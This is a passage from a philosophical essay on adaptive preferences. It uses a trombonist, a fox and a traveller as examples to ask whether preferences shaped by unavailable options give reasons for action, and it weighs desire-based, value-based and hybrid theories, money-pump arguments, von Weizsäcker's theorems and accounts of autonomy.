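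Joseph Raz gives another argument, which Chang reconstructs. Raz thinks that, apart from mere urges, we want things only because we believe something about them is good. But then the good features already give us a reason, and counting the desire as another reason would count the same thing twice. T. M. Scanlon holds a slightly weaker view, on which someone who has a desire in the ordinary sense finds her attention turning repeatedly to considerations that seem to count in favour of the thing. A man who wants a new computer keeps noticing features that seem to him to be reasons to buy it, even if he knows that his old computer works perfectly well and judges that he has no reason to replace it. If that judgement is right, his tendency to see a reason does not create one.

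Scanlon's account suggests how adaptation could mislead someone without giving her any false belief about the facts. After her disappointment, the trombonist's attention may keep turning to what is good about the trombone, and the piano's good features may no longer strike her as reasons, though they still are. On a value-based theory, then, she should worry about adaptation only so far as it distorts her judgement of what is worthwhile. She also still has her reason to see the surgeon. If playing the trumpet is worthwhile, that counts in favour of the operation, though probably not by much, since she already has another good instrument to play.

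Value theorists can still take account of what people want. Parfit points out that many reasons depend on our desires without coming from them. Because someone wants a thing, getting it may please her and failing to get it may distress or distract her, and these effects are what give her a reason to pursue it. Scanlon adds that when there are many good ways to spend one's life, it makes sense to choose among those that appeal. He calls this appeal a *subjective condition* on the reason. Being a philosopher has to be worthwhile in itself, but it is a better choice for someone who is attracted to philosophy. Likewise, the trombonist would probably practise the trombone more willingly than the piano, and so play it better and enjoy it more. These are good reasons to buy the trombone, and she has them only because her preferences adapted.

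Some followers of Kant also deny that desires give reasons by themselves. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they derive reasons from principles we commit ourselves to whenever we will anything, rather than from facts about value. Adaptation would then matter only if acting on the resulting preference violated one of those principles, and it is hard to think of one that buying a trombone would violate.

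### Feeling like it

Choices between ice-cream flavours look like a counterexample to value-based theories. If someone asks Maria to justify ordering chocolate rather than vanilla, she can surely say that she wanted chocolate. It would be silly for her to claim that chocolate objectively tastes better. David Sobel has used such matters of mere taste to argue that desires must sometimes give reasons. The usual reply is that Maria has a reason to order chocolate because she will enjoy it more, and that her desire only indicates what she will enjoy.

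Chang argues that this reply doesn't work in every case. She defends a *hybrid view*, on which some reasons come from the value of what we want and others from our wanting it. Her argument concerns *affective desires*, which consist in feeling attracted to something. One of her examples is a diabetic who wants a slice of chocolate cake. He knows that he dislikes the taste of chocolate and that a single bite would put him in a fatal coma, but the cake appeals to him anyway. He need not believe, or even be inclined to believe, that he has any reason to eat it. If so, neither Raz nor Scanlon has described his desire correctly, and the charge of counting a reason twice does not apply, because his desire does not rest on a reason.

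Chang notes that her opponents allow exceptions. Raz says that if someone has reason to take either a banana or a pear, doesn't need to take one rather than the other, and wants the banana, taking the pear would be irrational. Scanlon allows that when he walks to his office by one route "just because I feel like it", the feeling may be a reason, though a special and rather trivial one. When Chang put the point to him, Parfit, who dislikes the touch of velvet, agreed that disliking a present sensation may give a person a reason to stop having it.

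Chang thinks these exceptions show something about desires in general. She considers a donkey between two identical bales of hay, who would enjoy them equally but feels like having the one on the left. If he went right, we would want to know what reason he had that could offset his feeling like going left. So his feeling seems to be a reason to go left. Chang argues that if merely feeling like something can give a reason, so can any desire that involves such a feeling, even when there is no tie to break.

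A critic could object to the last step, since the donkey needs some way of choosing and a coin would serve as well, but we do not say that the coin gave him a reason. His going right might puzzle us because it is hard to explain, not because it is unjustified. But this objection would be odd in the case of velvet. A person who hates the feel of it has a reason to take her hand away, and her dislike isn't only a way of settling a tie.

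On the hybrid view, upgrading and downgrading change a person's reasons in different ways. Suppose the trombonist has upgraded the trombone and now feels drawn to it. She then has a new reason, in addition to whatever is good about playing it. If she has only downgraded the trumpet and the piano, and feels no more drawn to the trombone than before, her new ranking gives her no new reason of this kind. The balance of reasons still shifts towards the trombone, but only because she has lost her attraction to the piano, and with it a reason to buy one.

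Chang's argument doesn't depend on how an attraction arose, so origin matters no more on the hybrid view than on the simple desire-based view. The hybrid view also shares some of the simple view's difficulty with the cyanide case. If the chemist's urge resembles hunger, which Chang regards as a feeling that isn't an attitude towards anything, it gives her no reason. But if drinking cyanide really appeals to her, as the cake appeals to the diabetic, it is hard to see how Chang could deny that she has at least a slight reason to drink it.

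Other philosophers have since debated why attraction gives us reasons. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, argue that the reasons come from what it is like to feel attraction and aversion, and that desires give reasons only so far as they dispose us to have such feelings. Tanyi, in *Reason and Desire*, looks for ways to reconcile affective desires with the claim that our desires always rest on reasons. Shaw (2021), in *Do affective desires provide reasons for action?*, doubts that the feel of an attraction explains why it matters, and emphasises its function instead. If function matters, the origin of an attraction might matter too. If the function of attraction were to guide us to things that are good for us, an attraction that arose only because something else was out of reach might be failing to do this, however pleasant it felt. But such an attraction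 could also serve that function well, as an attraction to a good instrument that one can actually play seems to.

### Present wanting and future satisfaction

The value theorist's reply about ice cream relied on enjoyment, but enjoyment may itself depend on desire. Heathwood thinks an experience is enjoyable because the person having it wants to be having it. The scrape of fingernails on a chalkboard is horrible to some people and doesn't bother others, and neither group seems mistaken about the sound. A perfume can smell lovely at first and become unpleasant after an hour, although the smell is the same. The difference in both cases seems to be in the attitude rather than the sensation. But if enjoyment consists partly in desire, then Maria seems to be citing a desire when she cites her enjoyment as a reason.

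Heathwood says that she isn't, because her enjoyment consists of a taste together with a desire to be tasting it, and a whole can give a reason that its parts do not. He compares this to knowledge. Suppose that knowledge is good for us, so that we have a reason to acquire it. Knowing something requires that it be true, but nobody would infer that we have a reason to make things true. Similarly, desire can be part of what gives Maria a reason without itself giving her one.

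His other ground is that Maria will have the relevant desire when she eats the ice cream, whereas desire-based theories are about what a person wants now, or would want now if she deliberated well. Sobel considers this restriction a questionable choice of terms, since a desire theorist could include future desires. Heathwood answers with an example from Parfit. A smoker does not care about her distant future, and no amount of informed deliberation would make her care. If she gets lung cancer, she will desperately want to be healthy. But that future desire cannot motivate her or explain anything she does now, so it fails the tests that Williams and others used to support the desire-based view. If it still gives her a reason to stop smoking, then she has that reason regardless of what she cares about now, which is what opponents of the desire-based view believe.

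Heathwood applies the same reasoning to well-being. On a desire theory of welfare, a person's life goes well for her to the extent that she gets what she wants. But getting what she wanted doesn't benefit her if she has stopped wanting it. Brandt imagined that his six-year-old son wanted to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. If the son no longer wants this at fifty, nobody planning the party needs to take the old desire into account. And since an action can affect only what happens after it, whether it benefits a person depends on what she wants when the results arrive. So, contrary to what one would expect of a desire theory, we can say that satisfied desires make her life better, and that this gives her reasons, and still deny that her present desires give her any. The view may have trouble with desires about what happens after one's death, since the person will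 no longer want those things when they happen. But Heathwood's claim concerns only what benefits the person herself, and she might have other reasons to care about her grandchildren.

For the trombonist, this makes the future of her preference more important than its past. If her liking for the trombone lasts, buying one will satisfy a desire she still has, and she will benefit as much as the woman who always preferred it. Now suppose her liking is part of getting over the trumpet and will fade by next spring, after which she will again prefer the piano. Her present desire is the same in both cases, so on the simple desire-based theory she has the same reason to buy a trombone. If only future satisfaction matters, she should buy the trombone in the first case and the piano in the second. How she came to prefer the trombone then matters only as evidence of whether the preference will last.

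The forecast gets harder if her choice will affect what she wants. Brehm's students rated the household appliance they had chosen a little higher afterwards, and someone who practises an instrument every evening for a year may become much more attached to it than the students were to their appliances. If she would come to love whichever instrument she bought, she can expect to satisfy her desires either way, and her current preference for the trombone gives her little help in deciding which to buy. She would have to compare how fully each life would satisfy the desires she had while living it, or return to the merits of the two instruments.

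The following table applies each theory to her choice between the trombone and the piano.

| Theory | Source of the reason | Verdict on her adapted preference |
|---|---|---|
| Simple desire-based | What she wants now | Gives a reason, whatever its origin |
| Idealised desire-based | What she would want if well informed | Gives a reason if it would survive vivid information |
| Value-based | What is good about each option, including enjoyment | Gives no reason itself; may indicate what she would enjoy or hide what is good |
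| Hybrid | Value, and also felt attraction | Gives some reason if she feels drawn to the trombone |
| Value-based, with a desire theory of welfare | Getting what she will still want | Gives no reason now; matters if it will last |

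## Is it irrational to let what is available shape what you want?

An adapted preference might fail to give a reason for action because there is something irrational about it. Elster clearly thought adaptation was suspect, since he gave *Sour Grapes* the subtitle *Studies in the Subversion of Rationality*. But he distinguished two standards of rationality, and someone whose preferences have adapted can fully satisfy one of them.

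### Consistent all the same

As Mongin explains in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* (1991), Elster's *thin* theory of rationality requires only consistency. A person's beliefs must not contradict one another, her desires must fit together, and her actions must fit both. The *broad* theory also requires her beliefs and desires to be well formed. Elster wanted this standard to be stricter than consistency but less strict than truth and moral goodness. A detective who follows misleading evidence to the wrong suspect can still have a rational belief, and a rational desire need not be morally good.

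The trombonist easily meets the thin standard. Suppose she used to rank the instruments

trumpet ≻ piano ≻ trombone,

and now ranks them

trombone ≻ trumpet ≻ piano.

Neither ranking contains a contradiction, and she never holds both at once. If she buys a trombone, she does what her present ranking recommends.

Economists often make the stronger assumption that a person's preference between two options doesn't depend on whether a third is available. The trombonist violates this condition, because she preferred the piano to the trombone while she could hope to play the trumpet, and the trombone to the piano when she couldn't. Mongin thinks that the most general definitions of consistency should include a condition of this kind. But the condition compares preferences in different situations, and a person can consistently want soup in January and salad in July. We would need an argument that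 a ranking shouldn't depend on availability, even though it can depend on the weather. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) note in *Preference Change* that decision theorists have assumed for most of their discipline's history that preferences stay the same. This assumption made their theories simpler, but it doesn't show that people whose preferences change are irrational.

The thin theory is even less useful for criticizing preferences that limits have shaped from the start. The girl who never thought of becoming a pilot may not rank flying planes at all. Mongin points out that rationality doesn't seem to require a preference between every two options, so a gap in her ranking is not an inconsistency. He also doubts that people can always evaluate options they know are only logically possible. Elster compares how people before and after the Industrial Revolution would rate the same societies,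 which assumes that pre-industrial people could rate an industrial society they had never seen.

Critics who call adaptation irrational therefore have to appeal to a broader standard. Elster's standard for desires is autonomy, and Colburn (2011) argues in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* that adaptation undermines autonomy through influences the person is necessarily unaware of. Other critics focus on the reasoning behind the new preference, or on what could happen to someone who acts on it.

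### Losing touch with one's reasons

Suppose Leo applies for jobs at a newspaper and a bank. He ranks the newspaper higher because its work is more varied, and variety matters more to him than pay. The newspaper turns him down, and he comes to rank the bank higher. Yet he still believes the newspaper's work is more varied and still cares more about variety than pay, so any reasons he could give would support his old ranking.

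Luc Bovens thinks sour grapes typically involves a mismatch of this kind. In *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992), he argues that character planning leaves a person with a coherent structure of preferences but sour grapes does not. As Colburn explains the proposal, the person with sour grapes changes her preference between two particular things without thinking about which kinds of thing are desirable. A character planner can adjust her reasons as well. If Leo taught himself to care more about pay, perhaps by thinking about what he could do with the money, he would have a reason to rank the bank higher. He would also have to rank other jobs differently, including ones he could still get.

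The mismatch does look like a failure of rationality, one that Leo could discover for himself. But it can arise only when someone has reasons for a preference. If Maria goes off chocolate ice cream when she can no longer get it, she may never have had a reason to like it better than vanilla, in which case her new preference doesn't conflict with any reason of hers. The trombonist has Leo's problem if she preferred the piano because she could play a tune and its harmony together and still thinks this is the most important thing about an instrument, but not if she now cares more about playing in a band.

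In *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building* (2003), David Zimmerman rejects Bovens's focus on the content of preferences, arguing that it leads Bovens to overlook some important variants of sour grapes. In one of his examples, a fox wants to believe that all vermilion grapes are sour, and succeeds. His low opinion of the bunch on the wall now fits his reasons, because he thinks the same of the whole kind. His reasoning is still bad, because he acquired the general belief to feel better about one bunch. Coherence is therefore not enough to show that a preference has adapted rationally.

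Zimmerman also worries about *self-abnegation*, in which someone whose options have become drastically limited consciously tries to get rid of the desires that now make her unhappy. A prisoner might train himself to value nothing that he can't find in his cell. If he adjusted his reasons along with his preferences, they could end up as coherent as any Stoic's. Zimmerman raised this as a problem for Elster's distinction between sour grapes and character planning, but it also limits how much we can learn from coherence. Even if the prisoner reasons well at each step, we may wonder whether he is cultivating values of his own or merely giving up the ones he had.

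Eftekhari (2021), in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, proposes a different error, in which people who adapt sometimes change the meaning of the reasons they give for their preferences. Leo would make this mistake if he used to call newspaper work varied because a reporter covers a trial one day and a flood the next, but now calls it monotonous because every day ends with a deadline. He has learned nothing new about the work, and has changed what he counts as variety because he could not get the job. His ranking now matches his stated reasons, so he would pass Bovens's test despite the error.

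People can also keep the same meanings but change how much weight they give to each reason. Eftekhari imagines a car buyer who cares more about fuel efficiency than about an elegant interior because she has a long commute. If she can't buy the more efficient car, she still has the commute, so she has no reason to care less about fuel efficiency. Whether the car is available is logically unrelated to how efficient it is and to how much efficiency matters to her.

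She can still stop longing for the efficient car. On Eftekhari's account, feasibility is one of the things a person may consider when she forms an overall judgement about what to pursue. A dieter can turn down a dessert because of his long-term plans without persuading himself that it would taste bad. Similarly, the buyer can come to want another car while admitting that the first would have suited her commute better. Eftekhari doesn't think feasibility should always decide the matter, since some people keep pursuing an infeasible goal because giving it up would betray their most cherished values. So only some adaptive preferences involve the error, and Eftekhari calls even those only prima facie irrational, meaning irrational unless some further consideration excuses them.

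Eftekhari offers this account partly in reply to Dorsey, who doubts that adaptation itself is what makes any of these preferences problematic. But a sceptic could reply that if a woman with that commute ought to care more about fuel, the buyer's new weights are wrong however she came by them, and would be equally wrong if she had taken them from a magazine. If the commute leaves open how much she ought to care about fuel, her new weights are as acceptable as the old ones, and it isn't obvious what she has done wrong.

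A defender of the account could answer that people can reason badly and still reach an acceptable conclusion. A juror who votes to convict because he dislikes the defendant's face has reasoned badly, even if the evidence would have justified the same verdict. The comparison works well if preferences, like verdicts, can be right or wrong about something, as value theorists tend to think. It works less well on a Humean view, on which someone who wants a thing for its own sake isn't trying to get anything right. But a Humean could still criticise the car buyer, because she wants fuel efficiency as a means to a cheaper commute and can be wrong about means.

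### Fitting wants to the world

Both Leo and the car buyer could have settled for what was available without changing their view of what wasn't. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), Breakey calls this *Hellenistic adaptation*, in which a person stops wanting something because he thinks wanting it is unlikely to make him happy in his situation. In *sour grapes*, he decides that the thing is undesirable because he can't have it, which changes his understanding of reality to fit his preferences. Beliefs are supposed to aim at truth, and being unable to get something is no evidence that it is undesirable.

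Elster draws the line between deliberate and unconscious change, but Breakey allows Hellenistic adaptation to be largely unconscious. The person must be aware at some level that he isn't getting what he wants, be dissatisfied with this, and have no reason to expect improvement. A man who gets over a former girlfriend without deciding to can therefore have adapted quite reasonably, provided he has actually stopped wanting her back and isn't merely spending his time on other things.

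Breakey also describes three other changes that people may confuse with these two. Someone may come to believe that a desire is morally wrong, and resist it while still having it. She may become so resigned that she no longer treats her own happiness as a reason for anyone to act. Or she may develop a habit of thinking only about a thing's defects, and work up a dislike that hides a desire she still has. Breakey thinks that many of Elster's examples are of this last kind, which would explain why they involve scorn for the unattainable more often than love of the attainable, why the scorn goes further than it needs to, and why it vanishes quickly if the promotion or the lover becomes available.

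Breakey argues that a person should adapt in the Hellenistic way mainly because it will probably make him happier. He avoids the disappointment of failing and the anxiety of depending on luck. Some wants are also unpleasant to have, like an itch, and a hopeless want takes time and effort away from things he could achieve. These are real benefits of losing the desire, but they don't show that the thing was not worth wanting, just as a large bribe for believing that the earth is flat would give someone a reason to acquire the belief but no evidence for it.

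Breakey's adapter doesn't confuse these two kinds of reason, since he can admit that the grapes are delicious. He is then irrational only if it is irrational to stop wanting something one still regards as good, and on most views it isn't. Nobody could want every good thing, and a person can lose interest in the violin without thinking less of it. It is harder to say how much he may give up in this way, because someone with very few options could reason himself out of wanting almost anything.

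Breakey tries to reduce this worry by connecting what is good for people with what they can do. He cites Martha Nussbaum, who accepts that we are better off for having given up the childish wish to fly. He suggests that values may be meeting places between a person's will and the world. This is persuasive about limits that all people share, but the trombonist's lips limit only her, and most people can learn the trumpet. Breakey grants that our inability to achieve something is poor evidence that it is not worth pursuing. The trombonist's case for adapting must therefore rest mainly on the frustration she will avoid.

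### Going round in circles

Someone can also show that preferences are faulty by showing how a trader could profit from them. If Clara prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a little each time to get what she prefers, a trader can lead her from tea to juice, then to coffee and back to tea. She ends up with the drink she started with and less money. Philosophers and economists call this a *money pump*. The trombonist's preferences are never circular at any one time, but perhaps a trader could still pump someone whose preferences change between trades.

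Economists judge changes in the economy by how well they satisfy people's preferences. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker compares preferences that change with the economy to a measuring rod whose length depends on the table it is measuring. He argues that the rod may still be useful if we know how its length changes.

In his definition of adaptive preferences, what matters is what a person has been consuming, not what is available to her. For any basket of goods x, let P(x) be the ranking that she settles into if she goes on consuming x. Her preferences are adaptive in von Weizsäcker's sense if, for any two baskets x and y,

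if y ranks above x in P(x), then y ranks above x in P(y),

and the same holds for "at least as high as". Suppose someone living in Berlin would rather live in Paris. If her preferences are adaptive, then once she has moved and settled in, she will still prefer Paris. Getting used to something never makes her regret an exchange that she wanted to make. Preferences that never change also satisfy the definition, as a limiting case.

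An *improvement sequence* is a series of baskets in which the person, once used to each basket, prefers the next one. The sequence is *circular* if it returns to its starting point. Von Weizsäcker's first theorem is that, under certain conditions, a person with adaptive preferences has no circular improvement sequences.

He gives a short proof for a special case. Let u(y | x) be the utility of y to someone who is used to x, and suppose that nobody gets more utility from a basket than a person who is used to it. If someone moves from x to y because she prefers y, then

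u(x | x) < u(y | x) ≤ u(y | y).

The first step holds because the move is an improvement by her old preferences, and the second because she then gets used to y. So each time she moves and settles in, she has more utility than when she was settled in the previous place, which means she can never return to where she started. The proof assumes that we can compare someone's satisfaction under different sets of habits, an assumption the general theorem doesn't need.

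The theorem matters for exploitation because a money pump would make a circular sequence possible. Suppose a trader could bring someone back to her original basket with 2 less in her pocket, through exchanges she welcomed. If somebody then gave her 2, she would welcome that too, and would be exactly where she began. So if circular sequences are impossible, a trader cannot take her money this way.

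People who come to prefer what they don't have lack such protection. One of Elster's examples is a man who wants to be in Paris when he is in London, and in London when he is in Paris. If he starts in London with 100 and will pay 1 to switch cities, he pays 1 to reach Paris, changes his mind, and pays 1 to return to London, where he has 98. Von Weizsäcker's own example is a man who sells his piano for 500, finds that he values such a piano at more than 700 now that he doesn't have one, and buys another for 700. An owner with adaptive preferences would become more attached to his piano by having it, so he would not sell it for less than he would later pay to get it back.

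If the traveller enjoys variety and spent a pleasant week in each city, he might reply that he got what he paid for. The example shows him to be irrational only if he cares about where he ends up and not about the change itself. In that case he has paid 2 for nothing, and a trader could get him to do it again.

Von Weizsäcker infers that such people would tend either to learn from their losses or to die out over many generations. He also supposes that very strong adaptation would be bad for survival. Even if he is right, this would explain why we tend to adapt, but it wouldn't show that adapting is rational, since a habit can help a species survive and still lead one of its members to make mistakes.

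### What the theorem requires

Von Weizsäcker shows with an example that adaptive preferences alone do not rule out circles. Suppose there are only three baskets, and how a person ranks them depends on which one she is used to.

| What she is used to | Her ranking |
|---|---|
| A | B ≻ A ≻ C |
| B | C ≻ B ≻ A |
| C | A ≻ C ≻ B |

Her preferences satisfy the definition. When she is used to A, she prefers B to A, and she still does once she is used to B. The same is true of her preference for C over B and for A over C. Yet she is willing to move from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. If she pays 1 for each move, she returns to A with 3 less than she had.

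To exclude such cases, von Weizsäcker assumes that people always prefer more goods to fewer and that preferences are continuous, so tiny changes in a basket or in a person's tastes don't reverse a strict preference. He also uses *indifference curves*, which connect baskets that a person ranks equally. With two goods, he assumes that if two of her possible rankings give different curves through the same basket, the curves meet only at that basket. With more goods, he adds that if she can improve her position by going from basket x to basket z through some detour, she can also do so through some mixture of x and z.

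These assumptions suit a shopper who can buy slightly more bread and slightly less cheese, but they suit the trombonist less well because she can't easily exchange part of a trombone for part of a piano. Her preferences might still be free of circles, but von Weizsäcker's theorem doesn't guarantee it.

His second theorem goes in the other direction. It assumes that improvement sequences are never circular, and that what a person eventually buys at given prices doesn't depend on her initial preferences. It follows that her preferences must be adaptive, and that there is a fixed scale V such that she can get from x to y by a series of improvements exactly when V(y) is greater than V(x). The scale shows only where she could go by steps she would welcome, not how much she wants anything at a particular time.

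As a result, she might end up with something she would have refused if offered it at the start. Suppose that someone used to A prefers A to B, and someone used to B prefers B to A. If V(B) is higher than V(A), a series of small changes could lead her from A to B, each of which she would want by the time she reached it, and no such series could bring her back. Von Weizsäcker regards this as progress. He assumes that people prefer a path of improvements to standing still, provided they don't expect it to return to its starting point, even though they know their wants will change on the way. A skeptic might note that nobody asked her at the outset whether she wanted to end up at B. The theorem rules out a series of changes that returns her to where she started, but it allows one that takes her far from anything she once wanted.

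### Selling the grapes too cheaply

The fox's preferences change when grapes come within reach, whether or not he has eaten any. This could leave him worse off. Suppose he values a bunch at 10 when it is in reach and at 3 when it is not. He is *risk-neutral*, meaning he values a gamble at its average payoff. He owns a claim to a bunch he can't reach, and there is an even chance that somebody will put up a ladder tomorrow. Without the ladder, the claim will be useless.

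Today the fox values the grapes at 3, so he values an even chance of them at 1.5. A trader offers 2 for the claim, and he accepts. If the ladder goes up, he comes to value the grapes at 10 and buys the claim back for 9. He then has the same claim as if he had never traded, but he has lost 7.

It is the change that causes the loss, as we can see by comparing him with two foxes whose valuations stay the same.

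| Value out of reach, value in reach | Sells for 2? | Buys back for 9? | Money gained or lost if the ladder comes | Money gained or lost if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | No | No need | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 3 | Yes | No | +2 | +2 |
| 3, 10 | Yes | Yes | −7 | +2 |

The fox who always values the grapes at 10 thinks the claim is worth 5 and keeps it. The fox who always values them at 3 sells the claim and has no wish to buy it back. Only the fox who changes his mind sells it and then buys it back. He is still better off than the traveller, since he gains 2 if no ladder arrives. But on average he loses 2.5 to the trader each time he makes this pair of decisions.

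Von Weizsäcker's theorem doesn't protect the fox, because it assumes that a person's preferences change only because of what she consumes. The fox has eaten no grapes on either day, so his ranking should be the same on both, but it changes when the ladder arrives. Mongin's distinction between two kinds of dependence explains this. The traveller's preferences depend on his *state*, namely which city he is visiting, and he can go to either city from the other. The fox's preferences depend on his *feasible set*. Mongin complains that Elster treats the two as mirror images when they differ in kind. Von Weizsäcker's result concerns dependence on what a person has, so it doesn't apply to a fox whose tastes depend on what he could get. It also concerns baskets that people choose with certainty, while the fox's claim is a gamble.

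For the same reason, we can't use the theorem to show that adaptation in the ordinary sense is rational. The trombonist lost the trumpet against her will, so she didn't give it up as a step in an improvement sequence.

The fox could avoid the loss by looking ahead, without changing his tastes. Suppose he realises that he will buy the claim back if the ladder comes. By today's valuation, selling would bring him 2 now and an even chance of paying 9 for grapes he regards as worth 3, which comes to

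2 + ½ × (3 − 9) = −1.

Keeping the claim is worth 1.5, so he should refuse the trader's offer even by the standard of his adapted preference. If he could bind himself not to buy the grapes back, he would get 2 by selling and should accept. The traveller can likewise protect himself by asking what he will want when he gets to Paris. Either of them can be exploited only if he fails to foresee his own change of mind, so part of the fault lies in poor prediction.

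The danger also disappears if the adapted preference lasts. If the surgeon reshaped the trombonist's lips tomorrow, she would still prefer the trombone and would not rush to buy back a trumpet she had sold cheaply. Only someone who reverts as soon as an option returns is at risk, and there is little experimental evidence about how common this is. If Breakey is right about the habit of dwelling on a thing's defects, such a person may have wanted the thing all along and sold it cheaply because he misjudged his own desire.

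The fox's loss also doesn't show which of his two valuations is mistaken. He would be safe if he always valued the grapes at 10 or always valued them at 3. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists' common habit of treating departures from standard rational choice as mistakes and then trying to reconstruct the preferences behind them. Saying that 10 is the fox's real preference, hidden by adaptation, would follow the same habit. The pump shows that holding both valuations exposes him to loss, but it takes a further argument to conclude that the lower one gives him no reason to act.

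### Preferring fewer opportunities

In *A Choice Pump Argument for Adaptive Preferences* (2020), Annalisa Costella objects to the widespread view that a preference can be rational only if it is autonomous. She thinks its supporters confuse whether an adaptive preference is rational with whether it contributes to a person's well-being. She proposes asking instead whether the person is vulnerable to an *opportunity pump*, in which she loses options rather than money. The pump takes her from a larger set of options to a more restricted one, and leads her to strictly prefer the opportunities in the restricted set.

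Costella argues that adaptation is irrational when a person adapts her preferences over both the options and the opportunities they provide. This conclusion is narrower than the title suggests, since she does not argue that all adaptive preferences are irrational or that people who have them will lose money. A fox who comes to rank blackberries above grapes has adapted only his preferences over the options. He may not mind whether he lives beside a hedge with blackberries or one with blackberries and reachable grapes, since he would pick the blackberries anyway. He may even choose the second hedge in case his tastes change again. But if he strictly prefers the hedge without grapes, and would give something up to avoid having them in reach, his adaptation is irrational by Costella's criterion.

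This is a plausible sign that something has gone wrong, because an option that a person doesn't want usually does her no harm. But it is not a certain sign, because extra options can tempt us, distract us or take time to consider. Ulysses had good reason to prefer being unable to steer towards the Sirens, and someone who has given up smoking may sensibly prefer a house without cigarettes. Costella's criterion would need to exclude such cases, presumably by including a test of whether the person has a reason to avoid the option apart from having adapted to its absence.

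Two listeners raised other difficulties when Costella presented the argument. Olof Leffler suggested that adaptive preferences are problematic at least partly because people form them in poor or unusual circumstances, which the criterion doesn't seem to capture. Pete Faulconbridge questioned an example about a man who misses the deadlines for other careers and takes a consultancy job when it is the only one left. The man may have been irrational to miss the deadlines, Faulconbridge said, but taking the job doesn't show that he has come to prefer it. He may be like the tenant who rents a flat without a garden and still wants a garden.

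In a later article, *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, Costella discusses the related problem of measuring freedom. If we judge how free someone is by how highly she ranks her options overall, we risk concluding that she became freer by adapting to a restriction. Some writers have therefore suggested using only reasonable preferences, which Costella considers problematic and unnecessary. Whatever the right measure of freedom is, a woman can prefer the trombone without preferring a world in which she could not have chosen the trumpet.

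## Does the way a preference was formed cancel the reason it gives?

A preference can be consistent, well informed and immune to money pumps, and still have been formed in a way that makes us doubt it. Suppose a hypnotist had made the trombonist like the trombone. Many people would hesitate to say that this liking gave her a reason to buy one. Her actual liking came about because of the shape of her lips, which has no more to do with the merits of trombones than a hypnotist's whim would.

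The philosopher Donald Bruckner thinks that such a history usually does no harm. He defended adaptive preferences in 2009 and returned to the subject in *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011). In his view, many of the preferences that other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing, and what separates them from the bad ones is the person's own appraisal. We can set out the argument in steps:

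1. A person's ordinary preferences give her defeasible reasons for action.
2. Circumstances shape ordinary preferences too, including the options a person has had and the choices she has made.
3. This does not stop ordinary preferences from giving reasons.
4. Adaptive preferences differ only in that one of the circumstances is the unavailability of some alternative.
5. So we should presume that adaptive preferences also give defeasible reasons.
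6. The presumption fails if the person, on reflection, rejects the preference.

Bruckner assumes the first step without defending it and acknowledges that it is controversial. A value theorist would reject this step but could still use much of the argument. If ordinary preferences, despite their accidental origins, are a fair guide to what people will enjoy, then adapted ones may be too.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. The man who loves his grandmother's rye bread grew up with rye bread and without flatbread, and it is hard to separate the influence of having one from that of lacking the other. A critic could reply that eating rye bread at least taught him what it tastes like, whereas adaptation relieves frustration and could do so just as well if the attainable thing were worthless. But many ordinary preferences are equally insensitive to merit. A boy supports the football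 club nearest to his home, and forty years later nobody thinks he lacks a reason to go to the match. The trombonist may have gone off the trumpet to spare herself disappointment, but she may then have learned a good deal about trombones by playing one.

The last step needs a standard for reflection, because someone might think about his circular preferences and still approve of them. Requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding, for the reasons Sobel and Rosati gave. Bruckner admits that he has not worked out the right standard in between. In his 2011 reply, though, he says he would now be more explicit that the person must reflect on how the preference formed as well as on its content. The trombonist should therefore consider what she thinks of preferring the trombone because of her lips. The history of her preference can then cancel the reason it gives her,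 but only if she minds that history.

Some philosophers think that a person's talents also help determine which of her desires are worthy, so someone who sets very low aims to avoid frustration wastes her life. Bruckner resists this view. The view implies that the trombonist is making a mistake if she could have been a superb pianist, even if she approves of her preference and of how she formed it. But it implies the same about an equally talented woman who had always preferred the trombone, so it gives adaptation no special role.

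### Looking for a definition of autonomy

Elster thinks that adaptation undermines a person's autonomy, whatever she thinks of the result. In *Sour grapes*, he says that being free means being free to do what one autonomously wants. On this definition, a person doesn't become freer by unconsciously shedding wants she can't satisfy, though she may by shedding them deliberately. But Elster admits that he has no criterion for autonomous wants. He can list many processes that make a want non-autonomous, but he isn't confident that all wants formed in other ways are autonomous.

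In his later book, Elster treats autonomy as whatever remains after we remove the desires that processes such as adaptation have shaped. Colburn objects in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* that this is circular. Elster wanted to explain why adaptation is bad by saying that it undermines autonomy, but he can't say what autonomy is without first deciding that adaptation is one of the bad processes.

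Elster's essay offers two rough signs of whether a preference is adaptive. One is the freedom to do otherwise. If someone wants to do something and knows that she is free to do it and free not to, necessity isn't shaping her want. Suppose the surgeon's offer to reshape the trombonist's lips is still open, so she could take up either instrument, and she still prefers the trombone. By this sign her preference is not adaptive, although her lips explain how she acquired it. Elster may not have had such people in mind, because he regards adaptive preferences as reversible and would expect hers to fade once the trumpet became available.

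The other sign, which Elster proposes tentatively, concerns the ranking itself. A change in the set of feasible options may turn a preference into indifference, or indifference into a preference, but it should not reverse a preference. In his example, a free civilian ranks being a civilian first, being a prisoner in a concentration camp second, and being a guard last. Once inside the camp, he ranks being a guard first, being a free civilian second, and being a prisoner last. If he had become indifferent between being a civilian and being a prisoner, and still ranked being a guard last, Elster would have seen this as evidence of Stoic self-mastery.

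The trombonist also fails this condition, because she used to rank the trumpet and the piano above the trombone and now ranks them below it. But a woman who had deliberately trained herself to love the trombone best would fail it too, while someone who had slid into not caring which instrument she played would pass. Elster proposed the condition for cases in which we have no direct evidence of how a person's wants formed, so he could tolerate some errors. Still, the condition can't explain what is wrong with how the fox's wants formed.

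### The fox and the Stoic

Elster needs a way to distinguish the fox from the Stoic, because he disapproves only of the fox, though both fit their wants to what they can have. In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, Colburn finds three different contrasts in Elster's work and argues that none of them is adequate.

Adaptation and character planning are both causal processes. When a Stoic uses exercises to change his character, the exercises cause his new wants. So Elster does not distinguish the two by calling adaptation purely causal and character planning something a person engineers.

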